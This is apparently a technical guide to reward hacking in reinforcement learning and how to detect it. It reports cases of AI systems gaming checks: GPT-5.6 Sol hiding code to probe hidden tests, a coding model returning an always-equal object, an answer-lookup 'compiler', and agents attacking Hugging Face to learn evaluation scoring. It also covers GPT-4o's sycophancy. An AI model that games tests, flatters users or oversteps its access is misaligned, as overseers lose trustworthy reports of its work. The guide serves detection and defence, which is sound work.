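OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes an error that reversed the goal. The researchers were training GPT-2, an early language model with 774 million parameters, to continue book passages in a positive, happy tone. People chose the best of four continuations, a reward model learned from their choices, and the policy trained on the reward model's scores.

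A KL penalty kept the text close to ordinary English. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward model's score for continuation $y$ of passage $x$, $\rho$ is the original language model and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty, the intended reward is

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\rho(y \mid x)}.$$

Reversing the sign of the whole expression would reward the policy for text to which the original model assigns low probability, which is presumably why the researchers say that a flipped reward usually produces gibberish. But a mistake made while reorganising the code also flipped the KL penalty. Together, the two flips reversed $r$ but left the pull towards ordinary English in place.

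*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) gives the best policy for the intended reward $r$ as one proportional to $\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Reversing the sign of $r$ makes the best policy proportional to $\rho(y \mid x)\,e^{-r(x,y)/\beta}$. Suppose the original model $\rho$ assigns equal probability to two continuations with scores of +1 and −1, and $\beta = 0.5$. The intended policy would write the good continuation about 55 times as often as the bad one. The sign error would invert this ratio, but the English would be equally fluent.

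The instructions told labellers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, even if its tone was positive. Because the bug rewarded text that labellers would rate poorly, the policy quickly learned to write only explicit text, even when the opening passage was innocent. A more accurate reward model would have made the result worse, because it would have identified the worst text more reliably.

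The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after the run had finished. If their logs recorded the reward being optimised, the curve would have risen as usual, and the KL divergence would also have looked normal. Reading a few samples would have revealed the problem. The paper suggests letting any labeller halt a run, much as pulling a cord stops a Toyota production line.

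The same paper includes samples from training without a KL penalty. In one, the policy wrote "easily easily easily", and its second continuation of the same passage was identical. Repetition can therefore indicate a missing or ineffective penalty, not only a grader that rewards certain words.

### Passing the test without doing the task

A policy can also learn to produce what the grader checks without doing the task. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, observed this behaviour when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. METR tried to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) defines as the time people would need for tasks that the model completes half the time.

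METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In some attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than with any other public model it had evaluated using the same agent software, and the estimate depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts:

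| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The scoring rule can have a large effect. If a model makes ten attempts at a long task and solves it honestly in three, cheats in four and fails in three, its success rate is 30% with cheating counted as failure, 50% with those attempts discarded and 70% with cheating counted as success, so the task falls below, at or above the 50% threshold depending on the rule. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which is why the middle estimate is so uncertain. METR considers none of the three estimates a robust measure of what the model can do.

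These results come from a finished model, so they can't show which training rewards led it to cheat, and METR notes that the wording of prompts and tasks can affect the rate. But they do show that when a model cheats, a passing grade is not reliable evidence that it solved the task. A training run that used the same tests without detecting cheating would have rewarded all seven passing attempts in the example equally, whether or not the model had cheated.

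*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) quotes investigators who concluded that OpenAI agents under evaluation attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 mainly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

Human graders can have the same weakness as a test suite. In the GPT-2 project, OpenAI's researchers also trained a model to summarise news articles and Reddit posts, using 60,000 human comparisons for each. It learned to copy whole sentences from the source, 98% of the time for news and 71% for Reddit. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones in 84% of comparisons for news and 96% for Reddit. The researchers disagreed and thought the human-written summaries captured the overall message better.

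The instructions asked labellers to penalise inaccuracy but not copying. Copied sentences usually stay true, and a hurried labeller can check for copying much faster than for accuracy. Training did improve accuracy. When the researchers checked 30 summaries of each kind, 29 of the news summaries and 26 of the Reddit ones made only claims that the source supported, compared with 6 of 30 for the original model on each. But the policy had learned to be accurate largely by copying sentences instead of condensing the source in its own words.

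### Capability and sudden drops in true reward

A reward that works for a weak policy can fail for a stronger one. Pan and colleagues tested this by writing nine deliberately faulty proxy rewards for four simulated environments and training networks of different sizes on each. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment.

| Environment | True reward | Fault in the proxy | Did true reward fall as networks grew? |
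|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | short commutes, gentle driving | acceleration penalty too small | no |
| Traffic | short commutes, gentle driving | lane-change penalty too small | yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | short commutes, gentle driving | average speed in place of commute time | yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | short commutes, gentle driving | speed measured only near the merge | yes, suddenly |
| COVID-19 policy | balance of health, economic and political costs | too little weight on health | no |
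| COVID-19 policy | balance of health, economic and political costs | political cost omitted | yes, suddenly |
| Riverraid | survival with smooth movement | too little weight on smoothness | no |
| Riverraid | game score | survival with little shooting | no |
| Blood glucose control | low cost of treatment | health risk in place of cost | yes, gradually |

In one traffic task, the policy controls a car joining a highway from a ramp, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. Smaller networks learned to merge, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger ones learned to stop on the ramp. Suppose 20 cars travel at 18 metres per second while the policy's car merges at 15. The average speed is 17.9. If the policy's car stops and the others speed up to 20, the average rises to 19.0, but the stopped car's passengers never arrive. Pan and colleagues call this kind of sudden change in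 behaviour between smaller and larger networks a *phase transition*.

The COVID-19 policy set how strict social distancing should be. Larger networks tightened the rules earlier, which kept both hospital use and average restrictions low. But the public could not yet see signs of an outbreak, and the true reward penalised such early tightening as politically damaging. In the glucose task, larger networks reduced the patient's health risk by giving more insulin. At the paper's prices of $0.32 per unit of insulin and $1,350 per emergency visit, the extra insulin would save money only if it prevented at least one visit for every 4,219 units, and it prevented fewer than that.

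Greater capability sometimes helped. When the Riverraid proxy rewarded survival with little shooting, larger networks flew better and survived longer, so they passed more checkpoints and raised the game score. Network size was only one measure of capability. The other Riverraid proxy, which gave too little weight to smooth movement, appears as a "no" in the table, but longer training on it eventually lowered the true reward. In a traffic task, more precise control of the cars' acceleration also lowered the true reward, while the proxy reward stayed about the same.

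The researchers built the faults into these rewards, so the five failures in nine don't estimate how often real rewards fail. The COVID-19 and glucose results also depend on accepting the researchers' choice of true reward, since some people would prefer early restrictions or safer but more expensive treatment. The traffic result is harder to dispute, and it also shows a weakness in small trial runs. The sudden drops appeared between separately trained networks of different sizes, so a team could test a reward on a small network, see sensible merging, and then find that the full-sized network keeps the car stationary.

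A correlation between the proxy and true rewards doesn't rule out reward hacking. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 rollouts, once very early in training and once when the proxy reward was highest. It was positive in most cases where hacking occurred, though lower for the trained policy. *Correlated Proxies* later reused the traffic, COVID-19 and glucose environments. The proxies correlated with the true reward under ordinary starting policies, but optimising them still led to hacking.

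#### What later work has found

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) observed a similar reversal within a single training run. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, a language model for programming, on an incomplete test suite with three deliberate loopholes, and measured the true reward with a complete suite. The score on the incomplete suite rose to 0.86, while the score on the complete suite peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12 as outright hacks rose to about 65% of solutions.

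The model's written reasoning changed during training. On one sorting problem, it sorted the list at step 20. By step 40 it was returning an object that counts as equal to anything, and it described this as a valid solution. At step 80 it expressed doubt. At step 140 it wrote that the program did not solve the problem but would pass, and submitted it. The model therefore used the exploit before it described it as one. Between honest work and open hacking, Beigi and colleagues also saw more solutions that passed the faulty tests but only some of the complete tests. An engineer could easily mistake this stage for ordinary bugs.

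Comparisons between finished models show a less consistent relationship between capability and cheating. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gives models programming tasks that they cannot pass honestly, so any model that passes has cheated. More capable models generally cheated more on tasks from real software projects, and GPT-5, the strongest model tested, cheated in 54% of attempts on one set. But Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older and weaker Claude Sonnet 3.7.

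In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found the opposite trend. They asked coding agents to build 30 programs, ranging from a small file parser to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of each separate feature, while hidden tests combined the features as a real user would. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, and a hidden test would require both in one query. Nearly all agents did very well on the visible tests, but weaker models did much worse on the hidden ones. The gap also grew with program size. Among the worst tenth of runs, it grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in code length.

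Much of the disagreement arises because the benchmarks count different things as reward hacking. Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap between scores on visible and hidden tests. One agent did cheat openly, by writing a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up the answers to the visible tests. But an agent that honestly tries to connect its features and fails also produces a gap, and weaker models will fail more often. *ImpossibleBench* removes that ambiguity by making honest success impossible, though its results are weaker evidence about behaviour on ordinary tasks.

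A model's training, as well as its size, affects how often it exploits flaws in scoring. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cites a benchmark on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a model from the same family trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The paper calls this evidence suggestive and advises against inferring a general effect of scale from models that also differ in training, prompts and tasks. A reasonable reading of all these results is that more capable policies have more exploits available to them, and the rewards they train on strongly influence whether they use them.

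### From a symptom to a first check

Most symptoms of a reward bug can also have a harmless cause, often a change in the curriculum. Answers may grow longer because the token limit has risen, as R1-Zero's did, or because the grader gives too much credit for detail. Repeated wording may be a harmless result of the prompts, or a habit that some part of the reward favours, such as the GPT-5 models' frequent mentions of goblins or the self-praise that some language-model judges score highly.

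A sudden rise in reward on a group of hard tasks needs particularly careful checking, because GRPO reinforces an exploit most strongly where few legitimate answers pass. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) tested the effect of scarce legitimate rewards directly. Its policies solved problems legitimately for a period before some returned to hacking. When the researchers replaced the hardest problems with easier ones, one of two models never returned to hacking, while the other, which solved fewer problems correctly, still did. Limiting how many correct answers could contribute to each update made both models return to hacking sooner. A curriculum that moves to harder tasks too quickly can therefore lead a policy to exploit a loophole it had not been using.

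A useful first check distinguishes a reward bug from a benign cause of the same behaviour without another training run. Most of the checks below need only stored rollouts, a fixed set of prompts or a few scripted cases.

| Symptom | Likely reward bug | Innocent explanation | First check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers keep getting longer | the grader gives credit for length or for each extra claim | harder tasks or a higher token limit | measure length on fixed prompts; if it still grows, shorten some answers without changing their content and regrade them |
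| The same phrases keep appearing | the grader favours the phrase, or the KL penalty is missing or reversed | the prompts call for fixed wording | remove the phrase, regrade the answers and compare the scores |
| Episodes never end | a renewable reward, or a positive reward for every step | the policy hasn't learned to finish, or the simulator has stalled | compare each reward term in finished and unfinished episodes |
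| The policy quits early | step costs outweigh the expected reward for success, or a final state pays a bonus | the policy succeeds faster, or crashes are ending episodes | count the recorded reasons for ending |
| Reward jumps on one group of tasks | a loophole in a grader that those tasks share | the policy has learned a method that works on the whole group | read the newly accepted attempts and run tests that training did not use |
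| An ordinary event almost never happens | a penalty on that event by mistake | the policy wins or finishes before it can occur | script the event and read the reward it produces |
| Output is fluent but consistently bad | a reversed sign | a batch of unusual prompts | grade one clearly good and one clearly bad answer |
| Visible tests pass but hidden tests fail | the visible tests cover too little of the task | the hidden tests demand something the task never specified | run the reference solution on the hidden tests |

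## Detecting reward problems while the run is going

Most teams watch the mean reward, but it rises in a hacked run just as it does in a healthy one. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a language-model judge's score as a sum:

$$J = r_{\text{true}} + B + \epsilon.$$

Here $r_{\text{true}}$ is the true reward, $B$ is the amount the judge's biases add, and $\epsilon$ is noise. An ordinary log records only $J$. If the mean of $J$ rises from 0.50 to 0.65, the mean true reward may have risen by 0.15, or it may have fallen by 0.10 while the mean of $B$ grew by 0.25.

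Rare behaviour is also hard to see in the average reward. If 2% of rollouts switch from legitimate attempts that average a reward of 0.6 to an exploit that earns 1, the mean rises by 0.008. In a batch of 512 pass-or-fail rollouts, chance alone typically moves the mean by about 0.02.

### What to log

A useful log keeps apart what the mean combines. It should contain at least:

- Each reward term separately, before GRPO normalises the group. (Advantages within a group always average zero, so their mean carries no information.) A total reward can rise from 1.0 to 1.2 while correctness falls from 0.7 to 0.6 and style rises from 0.3 to 0.6.
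- The pass rate of each task group. If a group makes up 3% of the batch and its pass rate jumps from 5% to 60%, the overall pass rate rises by less than two points.
- The length of answers or episodes, and the share that reach the limit.
- Entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over its options: $H = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\log \pi(a \mid s)$. Two equally likely tokens give 0.69, and a 99-to-1 split gives 0.06. A fast fall may mean that the policy has settled on one high-scoring template, though entropy also falls as a policy masters its tasks.
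- KL divergence from the starting policy, per token as well as per answer. A run that keeps replacing its reference policy, as R1-Zero's did, has to compute this separately from its KL penalty. The total grows with length. At 0.05 per token, it is 10 for an answer of 200 tokens and 20 for one of 400.
- A costlier, independent score on a fixed sample of prompts.
- A random sample of rollouts for people to read.

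The independent score is the only automatic measurement on this list that estimates the true reward. It might come from a fuller test suite, a stronger judge or human labels. Suppose the policy answers the same 400 prompts every 50 steps, and both the training grader and the independent grader score the answers. Over a run as long as R1-Zero's, that adds about 83,000 answers, or 1.6% of the number scored in training. A growing gap between the two graders' scores is the warning sign. With 400 prompts and a pass rate near 50%, the independent score has a standard error of 2.5 points, so a single bad reading is weak evidence of a problem. If the team starts using this score to choose checkpoints or adjust the reward, it becomes a target too, and the team needs another score for the final evaluation.

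Reading rollouts catches faults that nobody thought to measure, but only if they are common enough to appear in the sample. Someone who reads 50 random rollouts has a 92% chance of seeing an exploit that occurs in 5% of rollouts and a 39% chance of seeing one that occurs in 1%. Reading high-scoring rollouts helps a great deal. If all the rollouts with the 1% exploit are in the top tenth by reward, a random sample of 50 from that tenth has a more than 99% chance of including at least one. A random sample of all rollouts is still necessary for estimating how common the exploit is, and a few rollouts from early in the run provide a comparison.

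### The over-optimisation curve

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how the true reward changes as a policy optimises a learned reward model. Human labels would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this model and trained smaller proxy models on 90,000 of them. They then trained policies against the proxies with PPO, mostly without a KL penalty, and scored the results with the large model.

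The true score rose and then fell. With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, where KL is the divergence from the starting policy, the curve that fitted the reinforcement-learning runs best was

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets the early gain, and $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimisation erodes it. Setting the derivative, $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$, to zero puts the peak at

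$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R(d^*) = \beta d^*.$$

With illustrative values of $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, the curve looks like this:

| KL divergence | 4 | 16 | 55 | 144 | 403 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain in true score | 0.92 | 1.29 | 1.48 | 1.24 | 0 |

For any positive coefficients, stopping at a quarter of the peak's KL divergence keeps 85% of the maximum gain. Continuing to four times the peak's divergence keeps 61%, and at 7.4 times the gain is gone. A team unsure where the peak lies therefore loses little by stopping early.

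Predicting the peak from early measurements is risky. The formula makes $R/d$ a straight line in $\log d$, so two independent scores are enough to estimate both coefficients. In the example, using the scores at KL values of 4 and 16 gives a predicted peak at a KL of 55. If the second score were 1.35 instead of 1.29, the predicted peak would move to 94. Gao and colleagues note that the formula probably fails close to the starting policy, where it implies an infinite slope.

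Random error in the proxy can't easily explain the fall in the true score. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise, optimisation partly selects for positive noise, so the true score rises more slowly than the proxy but keeps rising. If the noise and the true reward have equal variance, each extra point of proxy reward brings half a point of true reward on average. As Gao and colleagues point out, a true score that turns downwards implies a different kind of error. One possibility is that the policy has reached answers unlike those the proxy was trained on.

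Their other results show the limits of KL divergence as an alarm. Picking the best of 1,000 answers produces a divergence of only 5.9, whereas reinforcement learning needs far more to get a similar improvement, so a safe limit for one method is a poor guide to a safe limit for another. A policy can also drift in ways that don't affect the reward, or change its behaviour greatly with little divergence. Adding a KL penalty acted like stopping early and did not improve the true score at a given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same divergence, whereas some of Pan and colleagues' larger networks learned exploits that smaller ones had not.

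The same curve has since appeared in other settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted it to methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's comparisons as the true score. Its typical error was half that of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse, so the policies were exploiting more than length. The true score also peaked and then fell in Beigi and colleagues' programming run, where the proxy was a faulty test suite instead of a learned model.

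Gao and colleagues found that more preference data helped, but found no clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the team has $M$ comparisons and allows a KL divergence of $K$. They prove that the average gain cannot exceed

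$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $p$ is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once $K$ passes the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit, so the divergence a team allows should grow only with the logarithm of its data. The returns are small. With $p = 1$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the limit by 37%.

In experiments over that range, a reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the true scores. The peak gain followed $\sqrt{\log M}$ closely ($R^2 = 0.992$ with the smallest proxy), but $\log M$ fitted almost as well, at 0.990, and the square root was clearly the better fit only with the larger proxies. Aouad and colleagues tested picking the best of many answers and reweighting a fixed set of answers, and left policy training to future work, so their divergence budgets don't transfer directly to a PPO or GRPO run.

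### Finding the onset of hacking: CHERRL

A falling independent score shows that something is wrong, but not when it started or which feature of the answers the policy is exploiting. In an ordinary run, nobody knows either of these, so a detector can't be checked against them. Wang, Hao and colleagues built CHERRL, a training environment with a known fault, to make that check possible.

CHERRL scores every answer twice with the same model, Qwen3.5-27B. One judge applies the task's rubric and gives a clean score. The other looks only for a chosen feature and returns $b = 1$ if it is present and 0 otherwise. The policy trains on

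$$J_{\text{biased}} = J_{\text{clean}} + \alpha b, \qquad \alpha = 0.5.$$

Here $\alpha$ is the size of the bonus and is unrelated to the coefficient in the over-optimisation curve. An answer that has the feature and a clean score of 0.5 receives the same reward as a perfect answer without the feature.

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, using GRPO. They tested four features on both VerInstruct (instruction-following tasks) and HealthBench (health questions), for a total of eight settings. The features were particular words or phrases, blessings and similar warm phrases, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed three-part format.

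They defined the onset using two measurements. The first is the *reward gap*, the average difference between the biased and clean scores. Because the bonus is 0.5, a gap of 0.10 means about 20% of answers earned it. The second is *shortcut prevalence*, the share of answers scoring at least 0.99 that match a text pattern for the feature. They averaged each measurement over five steps and looked for the first step where both passed their thresholds. They repeated this for 12 pairs of thresholds, with gaps of 0.08 to 0.12 and prevalences of 15% to 30%. They used the most common result as the reference onset, and the earliest and latest results as the ends of an interval around it.

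Requiring both measurements guards against false alarms. For instance, HealthBench answers often end politely, so a high prevalence alone could reflect normal writing. A wide interval also means that the behaviour emerged gradually.

| Tasks | Feature | Onset step | Interval | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | warm phrases | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | particular phrases | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
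| VerInstruct | particular words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | fixed format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

No hacking appeared in the other two settings, warm phrases on VerInstruct and the fixed format on HealthBench. The researchers suspect that the policy produced these features too rarely for the bonus to reinforce them, and that hacking might have appeared with more training. A run that shows no hacking can therefore still have an exploitable grader.

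The odds ratio in the last column measures how strongly the feature was associated with good answers (those with a clean score above 0.5) during the first 60 steps, before any hacking. If the feature appears in 20% of good answers and 32% of the others, the odds are 0.25 and 0.47, and the ratio is 0.53. The policy found features with higher ratios sooner on each set of tasks, though the order isn't perfect across the two sets. The proposed explanation is that when a feature often accompanies good answers, training for quality makes it more common too, so the policy receives the bonus more often. A team could calculate the same ratio for features it suspects its judge favours, and watch those with high ratios first.

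Once hacking began, how fast it spread depended on how easily the model could produce the feature. When asked directly, Qwen3-4B produced the warm phrases, particular words and self-praise in at least 95% of attempts but the fixed format in only 66%. Format hacking took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% prevalence, whether the bonus was 0.3, 0.5 or 1.0.

The measured damage depended on the benchmark. On IFBench, an instruction-following test, the original model scored 31.7, the model trained on VerInstruct with the clean judge scored 33.3, and the model that had learned self-praise scored 23.7. On Arena-Hard, where a language model compares pairs of answers, the self-praising model scored 10.5 and the cleanly trained one 8.5. Wang, Hao and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge rewards some of the same patterns that the self-praising model learned. A team that had used Arena-Hard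 as its independent score would have preferred the hacked model.

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) uses a different threshold from CHERRL's. It counts a run as hacking once more answers exploit the loophole than are correct, or once the share of correct answers falls below half of the starting model's. By the first test, a policy that solves 40% of its tasks and cheats on 30% does not yet count as hacking, though CHERRL's thresholds would probably have flagged it earlier. Because the timing varies, the study repeats each run with several random seeds and reports the share that hack. Each CHERRL onset comes from a single run, so the exact steps might differ in a repeat.

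### An agent that reads the training log

CHERRL's known onsets make it possible to test detectors. Wang, Hao and colleagues built one, the Reward Hacking Detection Agent, from a language model with tools for reading rollouts and running calculations. It has access to the step number, prompt, answer, rubric and total score, but not the clean score or the bonus. It typically compares early and late answers, guesses what changed, counts how often the suspected feature appears at intermediate steps, and narrows the search until it can identify an onset.

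The researchers compared it with Claude Code, a general programming agent, and with fixed monitors that examine three rollouts at each of 16 evenly spaced steps. The fixed monitors also read the policy's written reasoning, but assess each step separately. The table gives results for the six runs that contained hacking.

| Detector | Runs missed | Total error, in steps | Approximate cost per run |
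|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent, with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 120 | $0.05 |
| Claude Code, with Qwen3.5-plus | 0 | 198 | $0.06 |
| Claude Code, with Claude Sonnet | 0 | 269 | $1.54 |
| Claude Code, with Claude Opus | 0 | 274 | $1.56 |
| Claude Code, with Claude Haiku | 0 | 420 | $0.46 |
| Fixed monitor | 3 | 217, on the other three | $0.003 |
| Fixed monitor that also sees scores | 3 | 300, on the other three | $0.003 |

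The agent's advantage comes mostly from its search procedure, since Claude Code made larger errors with the same underlying model. The format run accounted for 82 of the agent's 120 steps of error, although the agent's estimate for that run, step 383, was still within the wide reference interval. The fixed monitors were also unstable. In repeated tests on four of the runs, the typical spread in the fixed monitor's estimates was about 160 steps, compared with 8 for the agent.

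These results don't yet show that the agent would work as an alarm during a run. It searched completed logs, so it could use late, obvious hacking to work out what to look for earlier. All six runs contained hacking, so the comparison can't show how often the agent would raise false alarms on runs without it. The agent also sometimes found the right time but misidentified the cause. On HealthBench, for example, it labelled the phrase "feel free" as length inflation. The environment used one small policy and one injected bias at a time, and every bias left a visible pattern in the text. A real judge may have many overlapping biases that are harder to see. Still, at these prices, running the agent every 25 steps of a 500-step run would cost about a dollar.

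### Detectors that judge single rollouts

A log-reading agent looks for change over time. Other detectors score individual attempts, which suits tasks where one successful exploit is already a problem.

Belenky and colleagues trained a network with 14 million parameters on the Terminal Wrench records of command-line work, which took 15 hours on a laptop. The network turns each record into a list of 128 numbers so that records with similar labels lie close together, and a simple classifier then separates hacks from honest attempts. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts, the classifier caught 83% of hacks on tasks not used in training. On a smaller and easier test set, it caught 91% of hacks, compared with 71% for their GPT-5.4 judge.

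They estimate that the judge costs about $0.01 per record and the network about $0.000001. For the 5.3 million attempts in R1-Zero's run, the judge would cost $53,000 and the network about $5. The network's figure covers only electricity, so the true ratio is smaller.

The small network is easier to fool. It depends on the policy's written reasoning, and without that text it caught only 9% of hacks. A version trained without the reasoning caught 23%. When another model reworded the reasoning in 30 detected hacks, the network missed seven of them. In an artificial sequence of tokens, changing a single token raised the estimated probability of hacking from 0.3% to 88%. Using the network's output as a training penalty would be dangerous, because the policy could learn to change its wording instead of its behaviour.

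A 5% false alarm rate also makes individual flags unreliable when hacking is rare. If 1% of rollouts are hacks, only 14% of flagged rollouts are hacks. The share of all rollouts that are flagged is more useful. It would rise from 5.8% when 1% are hacks to 12.8% when 10% are, a change that would be easy to see in a sample of 1,000 rollouts. A detector that takes little compute can therefore run on every rollout to track this share, and a stronger judge or a person can examine a sample of the flagged ones.

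*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) uses statistical tests to detect reward hacking in games and simulated robots. Its six detectors check for signs such as sudden jumps in reward, impossible scores, unusual sequences of actions and a weakening correlation between the proxy and true rewards. On 2,156 episodes labelled by experts, 78.4% of the flagged episodes were hacks, and the detectors caught 81.7% of all hacks. They added less than 5% to the computation. But two of the detectors compare the proxy directly with the true reward. The researchers defined a true reward for every environment, which a team running a real system can seldom do.

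A 2026 revision of the paper turns to *evaluator stress tests*. Like the regrading checks in the previous section, these tests edit an answer in a way that shouldn't affect its quality, then compare the grader's scores before and after. The method requires access to the grader and one extra grading per edited answer, plus the work of making the edit. It can be wrong if the edit also removes useful content, and it misses any exploit that the edits leave in place. The 78.4% and 81.7% figures are for the earlier detectors, not this method.

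A team can also look for signs of reward hacking in the policy's activations, the values the network computes while producing each token. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) trains small classifiers on these values and finds that signs of hacking often appear there before they appear in the final answer. The method needs full access to the model, and the evidence comes from one benchmark and a few model families, each with a different pattern over time. A team would probably have to recheck the classifiers as training changes the policy.

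### A fault that only testers noticed

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that made it markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update passed its checks.

The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial in separate tests. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also believes the ratings probably added to the sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback.

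The offline evaluations generally looked good, but none that OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. The company then gave the model to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. OpenAI's measures in such tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the update had added to the reward. A model trained to earn approval can get good ratings by being sycophantic, so the user test was not an independent check.

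Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. They did not name sycophancy, and several were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between these impressions and the favourable numbers, and it released the update on 24 and 25 April. By Sunday 27 April, it could see the behaviour was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours.

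OpenAI called the release "the wrong call" and has since said that it will treat behaviour and personality problems as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and user tests look good. It also committed to adding sycophancy to its release evaluations. During a training run, the same policy would let someone who reads the rollouts and finds them odd pause the run, or at least order an independent check, without first having to say what is wrong.

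## Tracing a symptom to its cause

A warning sign in the log or odd behavior in the rollouts can come from the learning code, the environment, the reward or the curriculum. On a large run, changing each one in turn and retraining would take too long. A faster approach is to find tests whose results differ depending on which one is at fault.

| Suspect | Test | Result that points to it |
|---|---|---|
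| Learning code | train on tiny tasks with known answers | the learner misses the known answer |
| Environment | rerun a saved checkpoint on tasks it has attempted before | the new rollouts score differently, but the grader still gives the old rollouts their old scores |
| Reward | compare rollouts of the same task with and without the odd behaviour | the behaviour earns extra reward |
| Curriculum | continue training from one checkpoint, once with the old task mix and once with the new | the symptom appears only with the new mix |

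The learning code comes first because a broken learner can produce almost any symptom, and its tests take minutes. The environment test uses a saved checkpoint, which can't change, so if the checkpoint scores lower than it used to, neither the updates nor the sampler can be responsible. If the grader also gives different scores to the old rollouts, the change is in the grader. The curriculum comes last because its test is the only one that needs more training on the real tasks. A team can sometimes skip that test. If the policy behaves as before on a fixed set of prompts and only the training average has moved, the task mix is the likely explanation.

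A test that confirms one cause doesn't rule out the others, because two faults can act together. A harder task mix can lead a policy to exploit a loophole it hadn't used before, as in the *From Rebound to Remedy* experiments. Reward terms that are harmless separately can also cause problems when combined. D'Oro's *Wireheading and misalignment by composition on NetHack* describes agents trained on feedback from the language model Llama 2. The agents behaved as intended with either of two rewards alone, so testing each reward separately would have found no fault. With both rewards, they began wireheading, meaning that they manipulated the source of the reward instead of doing the task, but only with some wordings of the prompt.

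### Probe environments

Andy Jones described *probe environments* in a 2021 guide to debugging reinforcement learning. Each is a task so small that an engineer can work out the right answer by hand and only a few parts of the learner can cause a failure. Engineers run the three examples below in order. The numbers assume a discount factor of 0.99.

The **constant reward** probe has one observation and one action, and each episode ends after a single step with a reward of 1. Because there is only one action, the probe tests only the value network, which should learn to predict 1. AgileRL's *Probe Environments*, part of the documentation of a reinforcement-learning library, lists 1.0 as the correct value in its code. If the prediction never changes, that suggests a fault in the value loss or the optimiser. If it climbs towards 100, that means the code is ignoring the end of the episode and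 still adding future value to the reward, since with a discount factor of 0.99, $V = 1 + 0.99V$ gives $V = 100$.

The test for delayed reward uses a two-step episode. The observation is 0 and then 1, and the policy gets a reward of 1 at the end. The value network should predict 1 for the second observation and 0.99 for the first. If it predicts 1 for both, the discount is missing. If it predicts 0 for the first, the code isn't passing the later reward back.

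**A choice of actions.** This environment has one observation, one step and two actions, one earning +1 and the other −1. A new policy picks each about half the time, so the average reward starts near 0 and should rise to nearly 1. If the policy settles on the action that earns −1, there is probably a sign error in the advantage or the policy loss. If it keeps picking each action about half the time, the update isn't reaching the policy.

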